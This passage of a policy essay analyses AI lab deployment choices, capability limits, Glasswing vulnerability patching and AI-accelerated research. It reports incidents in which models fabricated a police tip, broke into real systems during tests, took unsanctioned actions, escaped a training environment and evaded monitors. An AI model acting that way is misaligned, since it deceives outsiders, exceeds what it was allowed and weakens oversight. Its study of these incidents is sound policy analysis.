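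In the best-known case, a model sent false information to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 on July 18 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has cut off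 live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

This case is little evidence for or against a gap between internal and public models, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already on sale, and a customer could have given it the same careless instructions. It does undermine one claim in *Beware delaying public deployment*, which warns that liability laws would delay release but not restrict internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. A false tip in a murder case is a direct harm to outsiders, though a minor one.

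The more serious incidents happened in hacking tests. Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among the models that broke into real systems before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four break-ins, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In those tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Separately, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on.

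These were tests in which people had asked the models to hack something, with the usual safeguards off. They are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but much weaker evidence that everyday internal use has done serious damage. Stopping such tests would prevent some accidents but leave labs knowing less about their models.

Anthropic's discovery of the fourth break-in is good evidence for outside scrutiny. The company's first search missed the break-in, which happened in January 2026. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August, while collecting material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

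### Limits on capability itself

People who trust neither release nor secrecy can try to limit how capable models become, so that there is less to misuse or hide. Proposals range from slowing progress to halting training completely.

Amodei's essay calls for slowing progress without halting training. His first reason is that AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. His second is that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective", going after targets that nobody had given them. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by common limits among labs in democracies and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to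 learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

OpenAI went further on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarises the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Astra is already a difficult case by that standard, because it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to.

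OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next, the loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Stronger models score lower, so a limit would forbid labs from training models that score below a certain value.

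Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs can easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Labs first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage.

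*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a lab could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some correct fragments a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a lab could instead make its model give one fragment in 100 a probability of *e*⁻⁵⁰, which would raise its loss by about 0.5 and its perplexity by about 65%. A model with a true perplexity of 6 would then appear to score almost 10 and pass a rule that prohibits scores below 8.

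Larsen and colleagues also suspect that today's models predict text well enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Unless labs also agree to stop improving their training methods, unused advances will pile up and allow a sudden jump in capability if someone breaks the agreement. They note that delaying release builds a similar backlog of unreleased capability. They still favour the proposal, because extra time is valuable and the labs could improve a bad standard later.

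A limit on computing power might avoid some of these problems. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict the computing power that labs use to improve their models, but not what they use to serve customers, since outside access "spreads power and information". Of these proposals, this one best fits the argument against a gap because it slows work inside the lab without restricting release. Labs would try to relabel research as product development, so their proposal would count doubtful cases as research.

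OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that cheated. Those are serious omissions, because a lab could exceed a limit with a model it never releases. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could in principle do the checking, but every frontier lab would have to admit them.

Mills reported in Axios in November, citing anonymous sources, that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff who have spoken under their own names have mostly not asked for that. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment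 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic also paused some training after its incidents and required reassigned teams to meet security conditions before returning to their old work. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that neither company is stopping.

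Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the usual objection to a halt, which is that America can't pause because China won't. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against seeking an agreement. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts the companies' sincerity because OpenAI's leaders were asking for restraint while the company worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Without such audits, a government would have little chance of detecting a training run that a lab wanted to hide.

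## How long a restriction delays misuse, and what defenders do with the time

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, predicting that hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. The plan works only if attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere for a while and defenders use that time to make attacks harder. A restriction probably delays misuse for hacking by a few months. Open-source projects have repaired only a minority of the flaws reported to them in that time, though many other repairs aren't publicly visible.

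### Why capabilities spread

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why a lab's lead in any one capability is temporary. Chips get cheaper, and better training methods get more out of each chip, so the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. More developers can then afford to reach that level, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer with a fixed budget can also reach a higher level than before, which they call the performance effect.

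Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds each year. A developer with $100 million could match it after about two years. The original lab could spend another $1 billion each year and get three times as much for it as the year before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead while their old capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these companies will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that governments should prepare for when many others have them.

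Open weights shorten the delay, because only one developer has to pay for the training. In the example, a company with $500 million could match the model after about eight months. If it published its weights, criminals and the developer with $100 million would get an equally capable model at the same time. Distillation could shorten the delay further.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its widespread availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that society should use this period to prepare rather than rely on the capability staying scarce.

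The time open models take to catch up is the longest delay a restriction can be expected to cause. The real delay may be shorter, because attackers shut out of a restricted model can use the first good substitute they find. That might be an open model, a rival's public model with weak safeguards, or an approved user's stolen account.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of this lag range from about three months to ten. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used the ECI, an index that combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for hacking alone. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calculated another general figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight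 Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | The best open model and the best public closed ones, on Artificial Analysis's scores | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best open and closed models on the ECI, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | The dates when closed and open models first reached the same score on tests with unpublished questions | 8–10 months |
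| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The best open model and earlier closed ones, on an index of hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models and earlier closed ones, on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. A general index averages many skills, and Interconnects AI warns that an average can hide one test on which a model does dramatically worse. An open model can therefore be within three months of the leaders overall but much further behind at hacking.

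Private tests probably show longer lags because developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. The same method gives a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, however. Testers who keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can make a model look weaker than it is.

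Even two general indexes can give different lags for the same model. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, matched GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that on Artificial Analysis's index, DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old. Epoch AI also publishes an average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, but that comparison includes closed Chinese models.

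The hacking figures are the most useful for deciding whether to restrict a model with strong hacking skills. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also lacked active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

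A long run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the open model. Attackers who wait for an open model may therefore get more attempts for the same money.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. The gap AISI measures has narrowed from the six to ten months it found for open models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

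*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing in June that restricting such abilities had become pointless. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open model at its release, but was "still significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. AISI also cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made. If Epoch's lag also applied to that jump, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was due between early October and early November 2026.

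All these estimates compare open models with closed models that labs had already released or announced, so they understate how far open models are behind the labs themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so an open model that matched it seven months after the announcement would be more than eight months behind Anthropic. But those extra weeks help only the defenders who have the model or at least know what it can do, which excludes a hospital that first hears of the danger from the April announcement.

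### What defenders repaired under Glasswing

The best public evidence about how defenders used the time comes from open-source software, which Anthropic scans with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. According to Anthropic, companies that find a flaw usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. Flaws therefore become public months after they are found, so running totals are more informative than published flaws.

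The security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's totals from May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the August update, and Anthropic (2026) published totals for November 2. A maintainer looks after an open-source project. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
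| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Flaws marked fixed, in Anthropic's public ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, draws on the bottom row to call 217 fixes from almost 38,000 findings "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Maintainers had fixed 217 of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them, and 193 were still waiting to be reported. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

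Anthropic's published definitions answer part of the criticism. The figure of 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger reveals details only after a waiting period, which may be why it shows fewer fixes. From late August to early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that VulnCheck used the count less favorable to Anthropic and sells vulnerability data.

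Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because most are still unchecked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) describes them as model-generated hypotheses. It is unfair to blame maintainers for not fixing flaws that nobody has reported or that may not exist.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own, so the growing number of duplicates doesn't support VulnCheck's inference that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic left them unreported. Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern is that Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people could find those flaws independently, attackers probably could too.

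Even Anthropic's more favourable figures show that maintainers patch flaws slowly. By November 2, they had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or 12%. Many of those reports were recent, so the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches were for those earlier flaws, about 60% of them would still have been unpatched more than five months later, unless Anthropic had since withdrawn many of the reports. By then, most of the lag measured for hacking skills had passed.

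Defenders are limited mainly by how fast people can work. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its models' findings, and by November the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2%. But *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company can't check findings as fast as its models produce them. The new service therefore sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, leaving the checking to the maintainers.

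By early November, Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, had judged 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by the August update, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A reported flaw that hasn't been fixed is therefore often much less serious than it first appears, and sometimes it isn't a security flaw at all.

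Careful checking before each report seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller effort that confirms every finding and includes evidence maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Those projects may have been easier to help than the ones Anthropic scans, but the result fits Anthropic's view that human review limits the pace.

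These totals exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products. Anthropic reported early in the programme that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The partners' repairs may have protected more people than the open-source ones, because partners can fix their own products without waiting for a volunteer. But outsiders can't count these repairs. In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic expected people to take its results on trust, and his objection still applies to the partners' work.

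### A six-month lag at different repair rates

Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 real flaws, the lab reports them all on the first day, and attackers get an equally good model six months later. If maintainers repair a share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, 1,000 × (1 − *r*)⁶ will still be unrepaired at that point.

A generous estimate of *r* assumes that all 629 patches went to the first Glasswing batch. Maintainers would then have repaired about 9% of the remaining flaws each month. The table also shows a third of that rate and double it.

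| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 885 | 833 | 737 |
| 9% | 686 | 568 | 389 |
| 18% | 452 | 304 | 137 |

At a repair rate of 9% a month, more than half the flaws are still open after six months. Doubling the rate would leave 304 open, slightly fewer than the 322 that would remain if the restriction lasted twice as long instead. A lab can't easily keep other developers from catching up for another six months, but it can pay for reviewers and help write patches. Faster reporting would also help, because if checking the findings takes the first two months, maintainers have only four months left for repairs, and 686 flaws remain.

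The number of open flaws is only a rough measure of the danger, because some flaws matter far more than others. At a 9% fix rate, maintainers who started with the 100 most dangerous flaws would finish fixing them during the second month. Even a short restriction would then be valuable, but maintainers would need to know which flaws to fix first, and Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide to that.

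Getting a patch to users quickly is as important as writing it quickly, because attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, an open model called GLM-5.3 built working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

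The rise came about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. It supports the view that useful hacking tools spread to criminals within months, and shows that restricting the most capable model doesn't prevent a large increase in attacks. Attackers also don't have to wait for open models to catch up, because they can buy resold access. If a reseller can open an account and pass on the model's answers, the lab is in effect serving customers it has never checked.

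But the rise doesn't show that the restriction failed. Attackers with unrestricted access to Mythos Preview in April might have done much more damage, including through flaws that nobody knew how to defend against. The absence of novel attacks could equally mean that the restriction kept the most dangerous abilities away from criminals or that criminals didn't need them, because so many organisations neglect basic security.

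The number of flaws that attackers exploit doesn't settle the question either. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity said in an interview with Open Source Security (2026) that recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year, while the number of exploited ones wasn't growing from year to year. This could mean that most new findings are of little use to attackers, that people patched the important ones in time, or that attackers hadn't yet had time to exploit them. The interview also took place in August, before the rise that the NCSC reported.

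If ordinary precautions stop nearly all current attacks, as the NCSC's finding suggests, many organisations would gain more from using the time to install existing updates and secure their accounts than from another thousand discoveries in open-source code. Glasswing still has value, because ordinary precautions offer less protection against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. But a programme that mainly finds new flaws prepares for future attacks and does little to stop current ones.

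Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been in 2026 if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Simply comparing attacks before and after September isn't enough to measure the restriction's effect, because any of several changes could have contributed to the reported rise. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra that month, open models kept improving, and security agencies may have been looking harder for signs of AI.

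It would help if investigators established and recorded which model the attackers used in each attack, how they got it, which flaw they exploited, and whether a patch was available. If most victims had ignored a patch for months, a longer restriction would have done little for them. If attackers were using flaws that a restricted model had found but maintainers hadn't yet repaired, a longer restriction and faster repair would both help more. Labs could also publish repair times for all the flaws reported in a given month, and Glasswing's partners could do the same for their own products.

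An experiment could measure the benefit of a head start more directly. Anthropic could choose at random which eligible open-source projects to scan first, then compare them six months later with those still waiting. Real attacks would probably be too rare to give a quick answer, so testers could instead run the best open model available at that point against private copies of the software in both groups and count how many it broke into.

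## How much a lab gains from using a model alone

A restriction that gives defenders six months to prepare also gives the lab's staff six months with a model that almost nobody else has. The size of the lab's lead over everyone outside will depend on how much the model speeds up research. If the speedup is large, even a short delay could create a large lead.

A lab's staff can use a model for research whether or not customers can buy it, and they work about as fast either way, except that serving customers takes up chips the staff could use. Keeping the model to itself gives the lab a further advantage only because outsiders have to work with something weaker, so the size of that advantage depends on how much better the lab's model is than the best one outsiders can get.

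The advantage can last after release, because the lab keeps whatever its staff discovered before then. In a November video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown describes the company's search for "compute multipliers", methods that reduce the computing power needed to train a model. With a fourfold multiplier, a training run that used to take 100 units of computing takes 25. Multipliers also combine, so two methods with a factor of 1.5 each give 2.25 together. Customers who later get the model don't get these methods with it. According to The Rundown AI, staff also keep the experience they gained while they had the model to themselves.

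### A three-month lag in one forecast

*Model access for third-parties* estimates this advantage using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The table shows how many times faster AI makes software research for a lab's staff and for outsiders whose models are three or six months older. Each ratio is the staff's speedup divided by the outsiders'.

| Date and stage in the forecast | Staff | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders, 6 months behind | Ratio |
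|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI automates coding | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029: AI outperforms top experts | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In three months at the June 2028 speeds, staff would do 8.4 months' worth of unaided research and outsiders would do six months' worth. At the February 2029 speeds, staff would do 21 years' worth and outsiders a little over two years' worth.

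Each outsider figure is the staff's own speed three or six months earlier, so the whole table comes from a single curve. The speed doubles about every six months around June 2028 and about every four weeks by February 2029. The large ratios therefore depend on the forecast that AI will greatly accelerate its own development.

These numbers describe one scenario, and *Model access for third-parties* puts question marks on both outsider figures for June 2028. It also says the table is likely to overstate the gap, because outsiders will often work in fields where AI helps less than in software research.

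That reason doesn't apply to a rival lab, which does the same kind of research as the leader. But a rival has its own internal models. If the best of them is one month behind the leader's, the rival's lag stays at one month even if the leader releases nothing. At the February 2029 pace, the leader would then be about twice as fast as the rival and nine times as fast as an outsider three months behind. Exclusive use would therefore give a lab a much larger advantage over universities and safety groups than over its closest competitors.

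### How much AI speeds up research now

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

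The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug the next models. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, as Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

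Both statements could be true. A tool can greatly affect how often a company launches models without making the models improve faster, and the situation may have changed between October and late November. But the report deserves more weight because it describes an assessment, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion without a number.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

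Anthropic's estimate was similar, though its public wording was more cautious. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

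METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lab gains from exclusive use today. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of Anthropic's speed, the other causes alone would have made Anthropic 1.2 times as fast, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. If AI's contribution grew steadily over the year, staff would be about 14% faster than people using a model from three months earlier. Three months of exclusive use would then give the lab about 12 extra days of research.

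METR thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI's contribution may have grown mostly in 2026. If all of that contribution came in the last six months, the advantage would be about 29%, or 26 days. Both results could be quite inaccurate, since METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3 times. But they suggest an advantage of weeks in late 2026, far from the ratios forecast for 2029.

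The gain may not stay that small. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Reaching it that soon would require the trend to continue through work that AI still does poorly.

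### Why code and spending don't measure progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly the company's research staff have adopted coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at API prices, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

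These figures measure what goes into research. An agent that works all night on a bad idea adds to the spending and the hours but produces nothing useful. Spending also rises if staff switch to a model that costs more per token. Willison guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for five or six weeks before its launch on September 3.

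OpenAI acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. That is closer to a measure of progress, but the company had much more computing power by then.

Anthropic's best-known figure measures output rather than progress. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the code went into exploratory tools and long-delayed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that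 more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap".

Even if all the code were valuable, faster coding would speed up only part of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share goes 8 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time at all |
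|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 20 times |

By the same formula, the 2029 forecast would require a lab to automate almost everything, including choosing what to study and deciding which results to believe. Research can go 84 times faster only if no more than 1.2% of the original work still takes as long as before, and 1,700 times faster only if no more than about 0.06% does.

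Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to the eightfold rise in code. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double code output. An eightfold rise means that AI has sped up the other work too, staff now use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa presents the analysis as a personal view, and some METR colleagues disagree with it.

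Staff estimates are a weak measure of how much a lab gains from a model. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because it was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

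Tests of research skill are more informative, and they show that AI is already very good at reaching a goal someone else has set but less reliable at choosing one. Given code that trains a small model, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's in 64% of them. But when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

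### The follower's advantage

A lab that builds better models with its own AI may also make it cheaper for others to catch up. The economist Parker Whitfill gives the example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9, without paying to develop the earlier models.

Suppose each generation costs $5 billion. OpenAI would have spent $15 billion by the time it had GPT-8, while the follower could reach GPT-9 for $5 billion plus the price of access. The follower would still need chips, data and a capable staff, and it wouldn't get the training methods OpenAI had discovered. OpenAI could also start on GPT-9 before it put GPT-8 on sale. The follower therefore saves the most when it can use the model to rediscover those methods quickly, which is also when the model is most useful for research.

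This gives the leader a reason to withhold its model, and the reason gets stronger as AI improves. In the forecast, giving an outsider the newest model three months early raises the outsider's speed from 2 to 2.8 in June 2028, and from 9 to 84 in February 2029. No plausible price would make up for giving a direct competitor that much help, unless the competitor already had a model nearly as good.

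A leading lab could instead sell the model but forbid competitors to build rival models with it, or limit how much each customer can use it. Whitfill asks how a lab could enforce such a ban, legally or technically. It could use filters, such as Fable 5's limits on AI research, but a competitor can split a project into ordinary-looking coding tasks or buy access through someone else. If these measures fail, the lab can still withhold the model, but that does little if another lab sells one almost as good, as OpenAI did with Astra within three months of Fable 5's release.

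### Chips, experiments and customers

AI agents need chips to run, and so do the experiments they propose. A lab that doubles its number of agents without adding chips has less computing power left to test each idea. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

A large training run also takes weeks, however fast an agent writes the code for it. If a project has two weeks of coding and then four weeks of training, instant coding makes it only 1.5 times faster. Researchers can avoid this wait by running small experiments in parallel, but small experiments can mislead. In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.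 But the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

People can also limit how much a lab gains. Anthropic found that its engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and that its staff were producing far more ideas than the company could pursue. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

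None of these limits is fixed. Anthropic now uses Claude to check code before people do. Brown says Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, whereas moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. A lab that can quickly use whatever chips are available will have less of a shortage. Still, the need for chips and experiments makes ratios like those forecast for 2029 much harder to reach than fast coding alone would suggest.

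A lab that keeps a model to itself also misses what it would have learned from customers. Staff notice when a model fails at AI research, which is their own work, but they are less likely to notice that it misreads hospital records or gives bad advice on Brazilian tax law. Exclusive use is therefore likely to help a lab most with AI research and least with products for industries it doesn't know. Labs also use revenue from customers to buy chips, so a long period of exclusive use could eventually slow the research it was meant to speed up.

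### What would settle the question

A lab could measure the value of exclusive use directly with an experiment. It would randomly assign comparable research projects to two groups, one with the newest internal model and the other with the best model sold to the public. Both groups would get the same computing power. After two or three months, judges who didn't know which group had done which project would compare the results.

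If the first group made 10% more progress, three months of exclusive use would put the lab about nine days ahead of where it would otherwise be. If it made twice as much progress, the lab would be three months ahead. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the advantage was growing, and running it at several labs would show whether Anthropic is unusual. The experiment would slow the lab somewhat, since half the projects would have to use the weaker model.

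Labs could also measure how much computing power they need to train a model to a fixed score, using the same kind of chip each time. If that amount began to fall faster, their methods would be improving faster, which lines of code and spending don't measure. To separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and experiments, labs would also need to record how many of each they added.

OpenAI already has a partial experiment of this kind. In August, it restricted work involving Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, but extra use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI could compare research results from before and after the change to see how much its research suffered from the substitution, although the security work done at the same time would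 complicate the comparison.

Outsiders would also need the date staff first used each model and the shares of the lab's chips that went to agents, experiments and customers. A lab that worries about helping rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, could give these details to evaluators in confidence and still publish the ratio between the two groups. Competitors would learn very little from that ratio about how to build a better model.

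## Whether access to a model gives people power

When a lab sells access to a model, people outside the lab can use it too, but they still rely on the lab. Whether wide access would prevent a concentration of power therefore depends partly on what kind of power customers get.

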